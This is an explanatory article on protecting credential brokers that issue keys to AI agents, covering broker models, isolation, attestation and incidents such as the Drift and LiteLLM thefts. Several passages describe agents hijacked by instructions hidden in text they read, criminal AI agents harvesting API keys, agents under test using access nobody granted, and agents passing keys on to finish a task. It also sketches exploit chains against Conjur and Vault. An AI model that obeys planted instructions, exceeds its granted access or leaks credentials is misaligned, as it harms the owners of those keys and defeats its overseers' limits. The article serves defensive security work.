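# Protecting credential brokers that issue keys to AI systems: isolation, attestation, key protection, rate limits and alerts

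## What a credential broker does and who attacks it

A credential broker stores an organisation's keys and passwords for outside services and gives programs temporary access to those services, so the programs never need the keys themselves. Brokers matter for AI because of agents, which are programs driven by a language model that call tools and outside services to carry out a task. An agent that answers customers, files expenses and edits code may need a dozen services in a day. The quickest way to set it up is to paste a key for each service into its configuration, but then anyone who takes over the agent gets all the keys.

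A credential is data that a service accepts as proof that a request is allowed. People mostly use passwords, while programs mostly use API keys and tokens. An API (application programming interface) is the part of a service that other programs call, and an API key is a long random string that a program sends with each call. Many API keys work until someone revokes them. A token does the same job but is usually limited to certain actions, certain data and a set period. The time from its issue to its expiry is the token lifetime, or TTL (time to live). Most keys and tokens are bearer credentials, which means the service checks the string but not who sent it, so a copy works from any machine.

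A broker handles two kinds of credential. Stored secrets are the long-lived keys and tokens that it keeps and that agents should never see. Issued tokens are the short-lived, limited credentials that it creates for one agent and one purpose. A thief who copies an issued token can use it for only minutes, but a copied stored secret works until somebody notices and replaces it.

### One request, from agent to outside service

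*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) describes a credential broker from end to end. In its sample request, an agent has to post a team's weekly summary in the Slack channel #engineering.

The agent first needs an identity. A separate program checks which software is running and where (a check called attestation), then gives the agent a certificate, valid for one hour by default. The agent uses this certificate to sign a structured request that names the service, the action, the channel, the permission it needs, the task behind the request and the lifetime it wants, here 60 seconds.

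The request goes to the broker's decision service, which holds no secrets. The service compares the request with written policy and the agent's past behaviour, then approves it at once, refuses it, or passes it to a human. A signed approval goes to the broker's issuing service, which fetches the organisation's long-lived credential from an encrypted store, uses it to obtain a token with only the approved permission and lifetime, and gives the token to the agent. The agent calls the outside service directly. When the token expires, the agent cannot renew it and has to start again from the identity check. Each step leaves an entry in a log that neither the decision service nor the issuing service can alter.

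### Three ways to pass on access

That sequence is only one of three models in Hartman's draft. They differ in what ends up in the agent's hands.

In the proxy model (Model A), the agent never receives a credential that the outside service would accept. It sends its request to the broker with a session token that only the broker accepts. The broker adds the real secret, forwards the request, and returns the answer. A thief who copies the session token can send requests through the proxy until the session ends, but the broker filters and logs those requests, and the thief cannot obtain the secret. This model works with any service, but it is slow because every call makes two hops. It is also brittle because the proxy has to understand the format of every service behind it, and when the proxy fails, every agent that depends on it fails too.

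Hartman recommends the issuing model (Model B), which the Slack request followed. The broker uses the stored secret to create a short-lived token, and the agent uses that token to call the outside service directly. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds all offer a mechanism for this, and GitHub can issue tokens that cover only chosen repositories. If a service has no such mechanism, the broker uses the proxy instead. A thief who steals a token can use it until it expires.

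To make stolen tokens less useful, Hartman adds the DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession) standard. The agent generates a new pair of cryptographic keys, the issuing service ties the token to the public key, and the agent signs each call with the private key. Someone who finds only the token, for example in a log file, can't use it. DPoP protects much less against someone who can read the agent's memory, which holds both the token and the private key. Hartman concedes that a thief who takes both defeats the protection.

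A short lifetime also doesn't limit the damage a credential can cause before it expires. In five minutes, a program can copy a database or, if its permissions allow, create a new key that never expires. Hartman acknowledges that even a short-lived token can cause significant harm, and recommends monitoring what agents do with tokens once they have them.

Some services accept only long-lived keys. For these, the draft's last resort is Model C, in which the broker gives the agent the real key and schedules its revocation for the end of the task. Anyone who steals the key can do everything it permits until it is revoked, and if revocation fails, the key keeps working indefinitely. Hartman advises against this model for anything new. It also conflicts with his statement at the start of the draft that "Agents never hold real long-lived credentials."

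| Model | What the agent holds | What a thief gets from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A: proxy adds the secret | A session token for the broker | Requests through the proxy until the session ends |
| B: broker issues a token | A short-lived, limited token | Direct use of the service until the token expires; less if DPoP applies |
| C: broker hands over the key | The stored secret itself | Full use of the key until revocation succeeds |

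The choice of model makes little difference once an attacker is inside the broker, because in all three the stored secret passes through the broker's memory at some point. Hartman calls this remaining risk irreducible for Model B, and it is no smaller for a proxy, which handles the secret on every call.

The draft has little authority. An internet draft is a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Kenneth Hartman of the SANS Institute, a security-training organisation, is the sole author of this one and submitted it as an individual, not for a working group. The only version on record is the first, dated 29 March 2026, which expired on 30 September 2026. It reports no deployment or measurements. It also shows signs of haste, with ten threats given in the abstract and eleven listed in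 the appendix. The draft is useful for identifying where a broker can fail, but it gives no evidence that the defences work. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026), a newer draft on the same problem, is valid until 29 January 2027. It combines existing standards, defines no new token format, and also keeps the underlying tokens away from agents.

### Four attackers

Which defence helps depends on where the attacker stands, and four positions cover most of the cases.

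An attacker hijacks an agent by steering its actions, typically through instructions in text that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a code comment. The agent's certificate is still genuine and its requests have the right form, so the broker has no cryptographic reason to refuse them. The attacker can obtain any access that policy allows the agent, plus any that a tired human approver grants without proper scrutiny. Hartman's draft requires the decision service to ignore the request field in which the agent explains why it needs access, because an attacker who steers the agent also writes the explanation. Agents can also misuse access without an attacker. OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR both reported in August 2026 that agents under test had used access that nobody had given them.

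A compromised issuing service is far worse. The attacker runs code inside the only component that handles stored secrets, perhaps through a software flaw or a malicious update, and can read secrets as the service uses them or make it create tokens that no agent requested. This is the only one of Hartman's eleven threats that he rates critical. His main remedies are to separate the decision to grant a credential from the step that issues it, and to erase each secret from memory immediately after use.

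Insiders, meaning employees or contractors with legitimate rights over the broker, can also attack it. An administrator can widen a policy, approve a request, register a new agent or switch off an alert, and each of these is, on its own, a normal part of the job. Hartman's threat list doesn't include insiders. The closest it comes is a rule that emergency access, which bypasses the decision service, requires two people, expires after 30 minutes by default and leads to a review.

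The last attacker is a thief who has copied a key and may have no other connection with the organisation. If the key is a stored secret, the thief can use it directly with the outside service, and the broker has no record of it. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* (2026) relays an example from the network company Cloudflare. Attackers took an account-wide API token from a system for building and releasing software. The token had no limit on which addresses could use it or how often. Investigators counted about 400 requests for database dumps in one hour, though Cloudflare did not confirm that the requests returned any data.

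One intruder can move between these positions. Someone who breaks into the issuing service for ten minutes and copies the stored secrets becomes an attacker with stolen keys, and still has them after the service is repaired.

### Thefts from central stores and from single machines

The theft of tokens from Salesloft Drift in August 2025 shows how much an attacker can gain from a central store of credentials. Companies put Drift, a chat assistant made by Salesloft, on their websites and linked it to their customer records, most often in Salesforce. Drift held OAuth tokens for each company, which let one application act in another without the user handing over a password. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025) that between 8 and 18 August intruders used these tokens to export large volumes of data from many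 companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the exports for more credentials, such as Amazon cloud keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August.

Salesloft later reported that the attack had begun months earlier, with intruders in its GitHub account from March to June. They then reached Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens from there. Drift worked like a credential broker, although it was not sold as one. It kept many organisations' long-lived credentials in one place and used them on their behalf, so one theft exposed them all. The customers' own security made almost no difference, because the tokens were valid and Salesforce accepted them.

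LiteLLM is closer to the brokers Hartman has in mind. It is an open-source gateway through which developers send requests to many different AI models. As in his Model A, the gateway holds the AI companies' keys. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* gives this concentration of credentials as a main reason attackers seek out such systems, since one LiteLLM proxy can hold a key for every provider it serves.

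Hartman's draft uses the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM as its motivating case and gives estimates of more than 300 GB of compressed credentials and about 500,000 affected "corporate identities". The draft cites two references for the incident. LiteLLM's own notice, *Security Update* (2026), contains neither number. The other reference is a news report in *Infosecurity Magazine* from the same month, so early press coverage is the only source the draft offers for its figures.

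A better count came in August, when the cybercrime-intelligence company Hudson Rock obtained the stolen archive. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the archive held 153 GB in 433,909 files, and that Hudson Rock traced 118,829 dumps in it to 2,488 corporate domains. Another security company, CloudSEK, found close to 2,500 organisations in a separate dataset of about 434,000 files, but stressed that its figures show exposure, not confirmed break-ins. The file counts are close enough to 500,000 to suggest that the "identities" in the early estimate may have been captured files, many of them from the same companies. The figure of about 2,500 exposed organisations is better supported, since two analyses reached it and none backs the estimate of half a million identities.

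In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain how attackers stole the company's publishing keys. LiteLLM's automated system for testing and releasing software ran every step in one shared environment, where the long-lived keys for publishing new versions were stored as plain variables. One step installed a security scanner called Trivy without fixing which version to use, and criminals had tampered with Trivy a few days earlier. The altered scanner read the keys, and on 24 March the attackers used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public store from which programmers install Python software. The versions stayed up for about 40 minutes.

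Any machine that installed one of the poisoned versions ran a program that searched it for secrets, including cloud keys, database passwords and the keys administrators use to log in to servers. The security company Trend Micro counted over 50 categories of secrets. The dumps that Hudson Rock traced came from CI runners, the temporary machines on which companies build and test their code. LiteLLM says customers who ran its official packaged proxy were unaffected because that package did not use the poisoned versions. So the secrets stolen in March came mainly from machines that happened to install a popular package, and the result would have been much the same with an equally popular package that didn't handle keys. The theft is good evidence against leaving long-lived keys in environment variables, but weaker evidence for Hartman's point about gateways that concentrate keys.

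A second attack, in October 2026, fits his point better. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises LiteLLM's analysis of the causes. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental platform for running agents. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform and extracted the GitHub token the platform used to submit code changes. That token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had narrowed its permissions, so it gave access to every repository. The attacker used it to obtain two engineers' tokens, then used one to trigger a malicious release on 21 October and the other to approve it. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack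 this year* (2026) carried an earlier version, in which the tokens came from the logs of a LiteLLM deployment. LiteLLM has since said that parts of its first updates were inaccurate and that its 23 October analysis is the definitive one.

Like the March malware, the October malware searched machines. It also attacked the central store by querying the database table where a LiteLLM proxy keeps its providers' keys. Wiz put downloads at about 49,000, The Vanguard USA reports. It is unclear from this figure how many of those installations could reach such a database, or how many usable keys the query returned. Whether a returned key is usable depends on how the store encrypts it and where the decryption key is kept.

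By then other attackers were going after such stores directly. CJ Moses reports on Amazon's security blog that between 3 October and 5 November 2026, attackers' AI agents sent requests to some of the company's decoy servers, which posed as services that give access to language models. The requests contained the agents' working memory, including records of the campaigns they were running. The agents ran on Artex, an open-source tool for testing the security of computer systems.

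Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes the largest campaign. The agents looked for AI applications open to the internet, extracted their API keys, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool, which paid for the language-model use behind further thefts. Operators told the agents to prefer companies' production systems to personal projects and to grade each key by what it could reach. Columbus Post reports that gateways with keys for several providers had priority, and that the agents often got in through simple weaknesses: default administrator passwords, half-finished installations and configuration files that anyone could read. The records list hundreds of targets, but Amazon could not verify every outcome, and some of the named targets may never have lost a key. The records are therefore better evidence of how the agents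 worked than of how much damage they did.

All these incidents involved copied keys, and the intruders in Drift's cloud environment and on LiteLLM's agent platform got inside a system that held other people's credentials. None of the incidents involved a hijacked agent or an insider. This may reflect which attacks become public more than which are common, since a hijacked agent's requests look like ordinary work and organisations seldom disclose attacks by their own staff.

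### A worked example with 400 agents

A hypothetical organisation runs 400 agents around the clock. Each makes 6 requests an hour to the broker, for a total of 2,400 an hour, or 40 a minute, or 57,600 a day. The broker keeps 20,000 stored secrets and follows Model B. Each request uses one stored secret and yields one token, which lasts 5 minutes. All the figures are invented round numbers, and real traffic would rise and fall with the working day.

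The number of tokens alive at any moment is the rate of issue multiplied by the lifetime:

40 tokens a minute × 5 minutes = 200 tokens.

Those 200 tokens draw on at most 200 of the stored secrets, or 1 per cent. If requests arrive evenly, a thief who copied every live token at once would have an average of two and a half minutes before each expired. Copying the store would give the thief all 20,000 secrets, which do not expire.

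By the same figures, the attackers inside the system differ in how fast they can use the stored secrets and in whether they raise the token count. One hijacked agent that keeps to its usual pace obtains 144 tokens a day. Even if policy let it request every secret, it would need about 139 days to use all 20,000 once. An intruder in the issuing service who creates 40 extra tokens a minute, doubling normal traffic, could do so in 500 minutes, a little over eight hours. An insider's speed depends on what the insider changes. For example, a policy that gives one agent wider access adds no tokens until the agent uses that access. A thief with a copy of the store adds none, because the copied secrets work at the outside services without a token from the broker.

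## Isolation: keeping agents, decisions and stored secrets apart

How far an intruder gets in the 400-agent organisation depends on what lies between the component they enter and the 20,000 stored secrets. Isolation means separating components so that control of one does not bring control of the next. The measure of isolation is what an attacker who fully controls component A still cannot do. Full control means that the attacker can run any code inside A, read its memory, use its keys and open any network connection that A can.

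Encryption protects a copied disk or database from a thief who lacks the key. People often mistake this for isolation, but a process designed to decrypt secrets will decrypt them for whoever controls it. Posta (2026), in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, gives this as the reason an encrypted store does not protect against an attack on the process that reads it.

Access rules that A itself enforces also fail the test, because an attacker can switch them off. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* describes a broker that relies on the agent's HTTPS_PROXY setting to route traffic to it. Ordinary programs follow that setting, but an attacker who can run commands alongside the agent can open a connection that ignores it. The setting therefore provides no isolation unless a firewall outside the agent blocks such connections.

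### What each boundary holds back

Hartman's draft contains a table of trust boundaries that answers the compromise question for each part of the broker. In plain terms, it makes these claims:

| The attacker controls | The boundary protects | What the attacker gains, according to Hartman |
|---|---|---|
| An agent | The program that issues identities | The agent's identity, until its certificate expires |
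| The program that issues identities | The decision service | The ability to submit requests, but not to approve them |
| The decision service | The issuing service | Approval decisions, but no credentials |
| The issuing service | The store | Active credentials, within the access rules of the store's hardware |
| The decision service | The human approval service | Automatic approvals only |

The claim about agents is right for a thief who copies a certificate and leaves, since the copy stops working within the hour. An attacker who stays inside the agent can keep getting new certificates, because the hijacked agent still runs the expected software in the expected place and so passes the identity check each time. This attacker still can't read the stored secrets or approve requests, as long as the agent can reach the broker only through the request interface.

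An attacker who compromises the decision service finds no secrets there, as Hartman's table shows, but can still obtain tokens. The issuing service accepts any approval that the decision service has signed, and Hartman forbids it to make policy decisions of its own. The attacker can therefore sign an approval for any outside service and any permission, in the name of an agent the attacker also controls, and collect the token. Under Model C, a signed approval releases the stored secret itself. Hartman's claim in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* that compromising the policy engine "does not yield credentials" is broader than his table, and it holds only for stored secrets under Models A and B.

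In the 400-agent example, an attacker who compromised the decision service could get the issuing service to create tokens from all 20,000 secrets, as fast as it can produce them. Separating the two services still helps somewhat, because each token leaves a log entry at a service the attacker doesn't control, and the organisation can stop the supply by replacing the key that signs approvals. An attacker who had stolen the secrets themselves could keep using them after that key was replaced.

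The claim about human approval is doubtful too. The decision service chooses which requests need a human, so an attacker who controls it can label a destructive request as low-risk. A human could stop that request only if the issuing service required the approver's own signature. Hartman wants approvers to sign their responses but doesn't require the issuing service to check the signatures. A few fixed limits at the issuing service would help, such as a list of the services each agent may ever use, but they would break his rule that this service never decides anything. That rule keeps the design simple, but it removes the only place where a second check could catch a forged approval.

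The split does even less against an intruder who controls the issuing service. That service both checks for a signed approval and holds the secrets the check is meant to guard. Hartman counts the split among the remedies because such an intruder cannot approve arbitrary requests, but the intruder can get the secrets without an approval.

The issuing service must be able to fetch any of the 20,000 secrets, because the next request may need any of them, and it presents the same identity to the store whichever agent is behind the request. This intruder could therefore obtain more than the active credentials the table allows for, even though erasing each secret after use keeps few of them in memory at any moment. Posta makes this point about HashiCorp Vault, a widely used secrets store, where a component that can read one section can read every secret in it.

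Splitting 20,000 secrets evenly among twenty issuing services would limit an intruder in one of them to 5 per cent of the store, unless the same software flaw let the intruder into the others. Posta's design instead requires a separate component, which holds no secrets, to permit every decryption. He concedes that an attacker who controls both the issuing service and that component can decrypt the whole store.

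A company that runs a broker for many customers must also keep those customers apart. The Drift theft showed the danger of letting one component use every customer's tokens. Hartman requires the provider of such a service to isolate each customer's policy engine and store, but not the issuing service. A provider could therefore meet the requirement with separate stores and a single issuing service that has access to all of them, and an intruder in that service would reach every customer's secrets. The test also has to cover attacks that come through a customer. Someone who controls all of customer A's agents and administrators should still be unable to access anything that belongs to customer B.

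Data can leak between customers even when no one has broken in. Hartman recounts that two SANS instructors, Brandon Evans and Eric Johnson, reported a flaw in Microsoft Defender for Cloud in February 2024, which Microsoft rated critical. Defender has access to all its customers' cloud accounts, and under certain conditions it could disclose one customer's security findings to outsiders. It was acting as a confused deputy, a program with broad rights that acts for someone who lacks them. A shared broker runs the same risk each time it chooses whose secret to use, so passing the compromise test is not enough.

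### Closing the way around the broker

A broker is effective only if agents can't bypass it. An agent might read a key from the secret store, a configuration file or the memory of another program on its machine, then call the outside service directly. The broker could not then refuse the call, narrow its permissions or log it.

Hartman cuts off the supply of keys by denying agents a network route to the store, permission to read it and access to files that hold credentials. Few organisations can be sure they have found every stray key, so he also recommends controlling the path to the outside services. A firewall can block direct connections from agents to those services. A program beside the agent can intercept outbound traffic and forward only requests that carry a valid token from the broker. Name resolution, which turns a name such as api.github.com into a numerical address, can return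 the address of the broker's proxy instead. An agent that already has the service's numerical address can skip the lookup and connect directly, so the organisation still needs the firewall.

*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a stricter version. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and a proxy on the host decides whether to allow each outbound connection. The proxy connects to the exact address it checked, because looking up the name again would give an attacker a chance to change the address in between. It also inspects the opening message of an encrypted connection before forwarding anything.

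Inside the virtual machine, the agent has only a placeholder for each secret. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value when it appears in the right field of a request to the right service, and blocks the placeholder anywhere else in traffic the proxy can read. The proxy also looks for the real value in several encoded forms, including base64 and hexadecimal. To read encrypted traffic, the proxy must present its own certificates to the agent, and *Tracekit Box* restricts those certificates to the services that need a secret.

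Data can still leak through permitted destinations. Two of the addresses used to download Go software fetch files on the caller's behalf, and *Tracekit Box* warns that they can relay data from the agent's workspace. Hartman expects this kind of tunnelling and suggests comparing the outside services' logs with the broker's to find calls for which the broker issued no credential.

His network advice also conflicts with Model B, which he recommends. Under Model B, the agent uses its token to call the outside service directly, but his firewall rule would block that connection. He also lists such a call, made with a properly issued token, as an attack scenario. The intercepting program resolves the conflict because it can let through calls that carry a broker's token. But it sits on the path of every call and has to read encrypted traffic to find the token, so it brings back much of the delay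 and complexity that Model B was meant to avoid.

### Short-lived tokens or no credential at all

In the first part of his series, Posta argues that Hartman's preference for issuing tokens over proxying is backward for most enterprises today. Posta's company, Solo.io, sells a proxy gateway, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

Both men accept that an agent may give away any bearer credential it can read. Posta adds that this can happen without an attacker, when an agent passes on a key to help finish its task.

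Posta and Hartman disagree about how far DPoP, the standard that ties a token to the agent's own key, can fix this. Posta grants that it would work if every outside service checked the tie, but he says most do not, and names GitHub's personal access tokens, API keys and the great majority of tokens for business software. He gives no count. Hartman's draft makes DPoP mandatory and sends calls through the proxy when a service can't check it. If Posta is right, a broker that followed these rules would use Model A for most business software and Model B mainly for the exceptions. The draft is inconsistent about requiring DPoP, since its minimal version issues tokens without it.

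Whether a broker can create a short-lived token depends on the service and on whom the agent acts for. The GitHub tokens in Hartman's draft are for registered applications, while Posta considers an agent that acts as a particular employee. The broker has no way to convert the employee's company login into a GitHub token, so the employee has to consent once in a browser and the broker has to store the resulting token. A newer standard called ID-JAG replaces the consent screen with an administrator's policy, but few providers support it yet, and the gateway still has to store the token it receives.

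Hartman describes an agent that holds a 60-second, read-only token for Amazon's monitoring service. He writes that an attacker who takes over the agent cannot move on to its database, Jira or Slack, because the tokens for those services do not exist yet. That is true if the attacker only copies the token, but one who steers the agent can request the database token next, if policy allows it.

A proxy doesn't solve this problem either. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which places a proxy beside each agent in a healthcare system, acknowledges that an attacker who takes over an agent can use its proxy, though they can't get the keys. A proxy does add control over each call. This one limits destinations, request rates and the amount of data per request, whereas a broker that issues tokens can't control what happens after it hands them over.

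*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* supports the narrower claim that proxying keeps secrets away from agents. It reports a September 2026 test of a vault that adds credentials outside the agent's process, in which all 16 probes gave the expected result. A call to GitHub succeeded although the code that made it contained no credential. Searches of 20 environment variables and 12 places where keys are usually stored found no keys. These searches covered only the agent's side of the boundary, so they don't show what an intruder in the vault could do.

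A drawback of the proxy is that it delays every call, while an issuing broker adds its delay only once per token. Infisical recommends placing the broker close to the agent because one agent can make hundreds of calls in sequence. For illustration, a delay of 20 milliseconds per call would add 6 seconds over 300 calls, while a distant broker with a delay of 150 milliseconds would add 45 seconds.

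An issuing broker and a proxy differ more in throughput. If each token in the 400-agent organisation serves 50 calls, an issuing broker still handles 40 requests a minute, while a proxy handles 2,000 calls a minute, or about 33 a second. One server can easily handle that, but an organisation a hundred times larger would have to design its proxy for the higher load.

Posta calls the proxy's token store a high-value target. An issuing broker's store is one too, but the proxy is a somewhat more valuable target because it handles a secret 2,000 times a minute instead of 40, and an intruder inside it can read and change the contents of every call. The proxy also has to process whatever outside services and hijacked agents send, which gives an attacker more code to probe for flaws.

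Other proposals try to avoid the choice. In Sweeney's draft, the agent holds a delegation token tied to specific operations and resources. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) describe a prototype they built in which the agent asks a local broker to perform a permitted action. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping a separate key for each service in hardware, so that an agent could use each key but not copy it.

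Posta has the better case for business software that accepts only bearer tokens, because a token held by the agent could be stolen from it, and the proxy's delay is usually tolerable. Hartman's model is reasonable for cloud platforms that can issue narrowly scoped tokens and carry heavy traffic, provided the token can't be used to create new credentials. Neither approach does much to stop a hijacked agent that stays within its policy.

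### A broker on the agent's own laptop

Hartman claims that the same security properties hold at every scale, from one laptop to thousands of agents. On a single machine, all the components run as local processes, and a credential proxy combines the issuing service with access to the store. He says the trust model is identical to a large enterprise's.

The compromise test gives a different answer. If the agent and the broker run under the same user account, an attacker who controls the agent can usually read the broker's files, including the key that decrypts its store. Depending on the operating system's settings, the attacker may also be able to read the broker's memory. The diagram still shows separate components, but there is little that the attacker can't do. Stronger arrangements exist, and each forces the attacker to break something different:

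| Where the broker runs | What an attacker in the agent must break to reach the secrets |
|---|---|
| Same user account as the agent | Usually nothing |
| Separate account, same machine | The operating system's permissions, or an administrator's password |
| Separate container, same machine | The kernel, which both containers share |
| On the host, with the agent in a virtual machine | The virtual machine's own boundary, or the broker's interface |
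| Separate machine | The broker's interface |

A container is a packaged program that the operating system keeps apart from others. Infisical rejects two containers on one host because they share a kernel, the core of the operating system, and a single exploit against it defeats the separation. Infisical advises putting the broker on its own host, which is hard to reconcile with its advice to keep the broker close to the agent, but a second machine on the same local network can satisfy both.

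A virtual machine has its own kernel, so *Tracekit Box* offers real isolation on a laptop, but only against attackers inside the virtual machine. The user supplies the secrets on the host, where the documented example takes a GitHub token from an environment variable. The malware in the March LiteLLM attack searched machines for such keys, and a poisoned package installed on the host would find the token no matter how well the agent was confined.

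Hartman's threat list weakens his claim about scale. It includes an agent that takes credentials from another program on the same host, and names shared development machines without container isolation as a remaining risk. He also requires hardware-based identity checks for enterprises but not for home users, so the two cannot have an identical trust model. A laptop broker still keeps keys out of the agent's conversation, its logs and any text it sends by mistake. This helps against leaks and against an attacker who can influence only what the agent writes, but it offers little protection once the attacker can run commands under the user's account.

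### Flaws in the software that isolates

Even when the secret store runs on a separate machine, flaws in its own software may let an attacker in. In August 2025 the security company Cyata published 14 flaws in two widely used secret stores, nine in HashiCorp Vault and five in CyberArk Conjur. They were logic errors in how the programs checked names, identities and permissions.

In *Exploiting a full chain of trust flaws*, Porat (2025) ran code on a Conjur server without a password, a token or an Amazon account. He assumed only that the organisation had enabled login through Amazon's cloud, set up as in Conjur's documentation. When a machine logs in this way, it sends Conjur a signed message, and Conjur checks with Amazon who signed it. Amazon handles these checks at different addresses for different regions, and Conjur built the address from a region named in the message. Porat replaced the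 region with his own domain and a question mark, which removed the genuine Amazon ending from the address. Conjur then sent the check to Porat's server and accepted the response.

Conjur also didn't check what kind of thing was logging in. Porat logged in as a policy, a set of rules that owned a group of client machines. Owning the group let him register a new machine under any name. He picked a name that Conjur would look up as a template and attached program code to the machine as its secret. When he asked Conjur to apply the template, it ran the code.

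CyberArk published the five flaws in July 2025. Beardmore (2025), in *Addressing recent vulnerabilities and our commitment to security*, gives severity scores from 6.0 to 9.1 out of 10 and reports no known attacks. Scores for single flaws understate the danger of the chain. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49828* (2025) describes the code-execution flaw as requiring a login, but the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium warns that attackers who chain the flaws need no login. Version 13.5 of the commercial product fixed the code-execution flaw, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49827* (2025) lists 13.5 and 13.6 as still vulnerable to the false login.

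The Vault attack required much more initial access. According to HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2025-14* (2025), the attacker had to be a privileged operator with the right to configure audit logs, on a server with a folder set aside for plugins. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6000* rates the flaw Important, not Critical, for that reason. This is an insider's level of access, but Cyata found ways for others to gain it. Someone with the private key of one trusted machine certificate could claim another machine's name and inherit its rights. An administrator could obtain forbidden root rights by asking for "root" with a space in front, because Vault checked the exact spelling before removing the space.

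In the last step, Cyata turned the audit log into a program. Vault let operators choose the log's location, the text before each entry and whether the file was executable. Cyata used a short script as the text, directed the log into the plugin folder and told Vault to load it. The flaw had existed for nine years. An attacker who reached this point could delete one file and make all the secrets permanently unreadable or, in the enterprise edition, send requests that the audit log did not record. A log that the store writes therefore fails the compromise test, which supports Hartman's rule that the log belongs behind a separate boundary.

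A firewall that let the Conjur server connect only to Amazon's genuine addresses would have stopped Porat's attack at the first step, despite the flaw in Conjur's code. Hartman recommends restricting the issuing service's outbound connections, and the Conjur case is a good reason to restrict the secret store's as well. This would also have made the Vault attack harder. Vault loads a plugin only if the operator supplies the file's digital fingerprint, which Cyata calculated from a second copy of the log sent to an outside server. HashiCorp notes that an operator might be able to calculate the fingerprint with Vault's own functions instead.

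HashiCorp's hosted version had the stronger limit because it gives customers' administrators only a subset of the system functions. They could not exploit the flaw in the underlying code, so customers stayed isolated from one another.

Outsiders have had less time to find mistakes in newer brokers than in established products such as Vault and Conjur. *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential* (Bhinder, 2026) describes an extension, written by an AI agent, that lets Infisical's broker read secrets from Vault. Bhinder warns that a bug in such code can leak a key, insert the wrong one or let requests through unchecked. Other AI agents reviewed the extension and found, among other faults, that it never checked whether its own login token for Vault was valid. Bhinder fixed or documented each fault, but the nine-year-old flaw in Vault shows how long such mistakes can survive in widely used code.

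## Attestation: proving which process is asking

Even an isolated broker must accept requests from agents, so it has to establish which process sent each one. Attestation is evidence of which software is running and where, and another party checks that evidence.

The older method is a shared secret. An administrator gives the agent a password for the broker, and the agent sends it with each request for the broker to check. A match shows only that the sender knows the password, and a thief may know it too. The password must also be stored in a file or an environment variable on the agent's machine, where the malware in the March LiteLLM attack would have found it. With attestation, the agent needs no password, because another program or a chip examines the process and certifies what it finds.

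Neither method shows whether a request is allowed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorisation, which determines whether policy permits the action. Attestation is a form of authentication, so the decision service must still refuse an expenses agent that passes the check and then asks for the payroll database.

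### How SPIRE identifies a process

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for naming running programs and giving them identity documents, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Hartman builds his broker on both. SPIRE consists of a central server and a helper program on each machine, called an "agent" (unrelated to AI agents).

1. The machine proves itself. When the helper starts, it sends the server evidence about its machine, such as a document signed by the cloud provider, a signature from a security chip, or a one-time code from an administrator. The server checks the evidence and gives the helper a certificate.
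2. The server tells the helper which identities may exist on that machine. An administrator has registered each one in advance, together with the properties that a process must have to receive it.
3. The AI agent connects to the helper through a local channel and presents no credential. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end and looks up its properties.
4. If the properties match a registered identity, the helper gives the process a short-lived identity document signed by the server. In Hartman's draft this is the agent's one-hour certificate.

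The identity document comes in two forms. One is a certificate with a private key, and the holder proves it has the key by signing with it. The other is a signed text token, which is a bearer credential.

An administrator chooses which properties to check, and each one depends on somebody's honesty:

| Property | Who vouches for it | Who could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's document about the machine | The cloud provider | The provider, or a program on the machine that submits the document before the helper does |
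| One-time code | The administrator who issued it | Anyone who copies the code and uses it first |
| User account that runs the process | The operating system | An administrator of the machine, or anyone who can start a program under that account |
| Location of the program file | The operating system | Anyone who can replace the file |
| Hash (digital fingerprint) of the program file | The helper | Anyone who controls the helper or the operating system |
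| Container's labels and service account | Kubernetes, which starts and places containers | Anyone with the right to start containers there |
| Container image | Kubernetes | The same people, and anyone who can publish an image under the approved name |

The last row matters because software can change while its name stays the same. In the March LiteLLM attack, a name check would have accepted the tampered Trivy scanner, but comparing its hash with that of a known good version would have led to its rejection.

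A hash can also fail to identify an agent, because many AI agents are scripts that run inside a general-purpose interpreter such as Python. SPIRE then hashes the interpreter's program file, so any other Python script on the machine produces the same hash. The organisation needs to package each agent in its own container and check the image's hash, or run each agent under its own user account.

Hartman wants each identity to include the user and session as well as the program. Two sessions of one agent run identical code, so an identity check can distinguish them only by something the organisation assigns, such as a container label. The check therefore depends on the system that starts the sessions, and whoever controls that system can start a container labelled with another user's name.

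An intruder with administrator rights on a machine can obtain every identity registered there, because the helper handles all of them and relies on an operating system that the intruder controls. The server won't give that helper identities registered for other machines. If the 400 agents in the worked example are spread evenly across 20 machines, an intruder who controls one machine can obtain 20 identities.

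The party that checks the evidence can also fail, as Conjur did when it let Porat's own server confirm his identity.

### Evidence signed by hardware

An intruder in the operating system can't simply invent the evidence that hardware attestation produces. This evidence can come from a TPM or a trusted execution environment, and Hartman accepts either.

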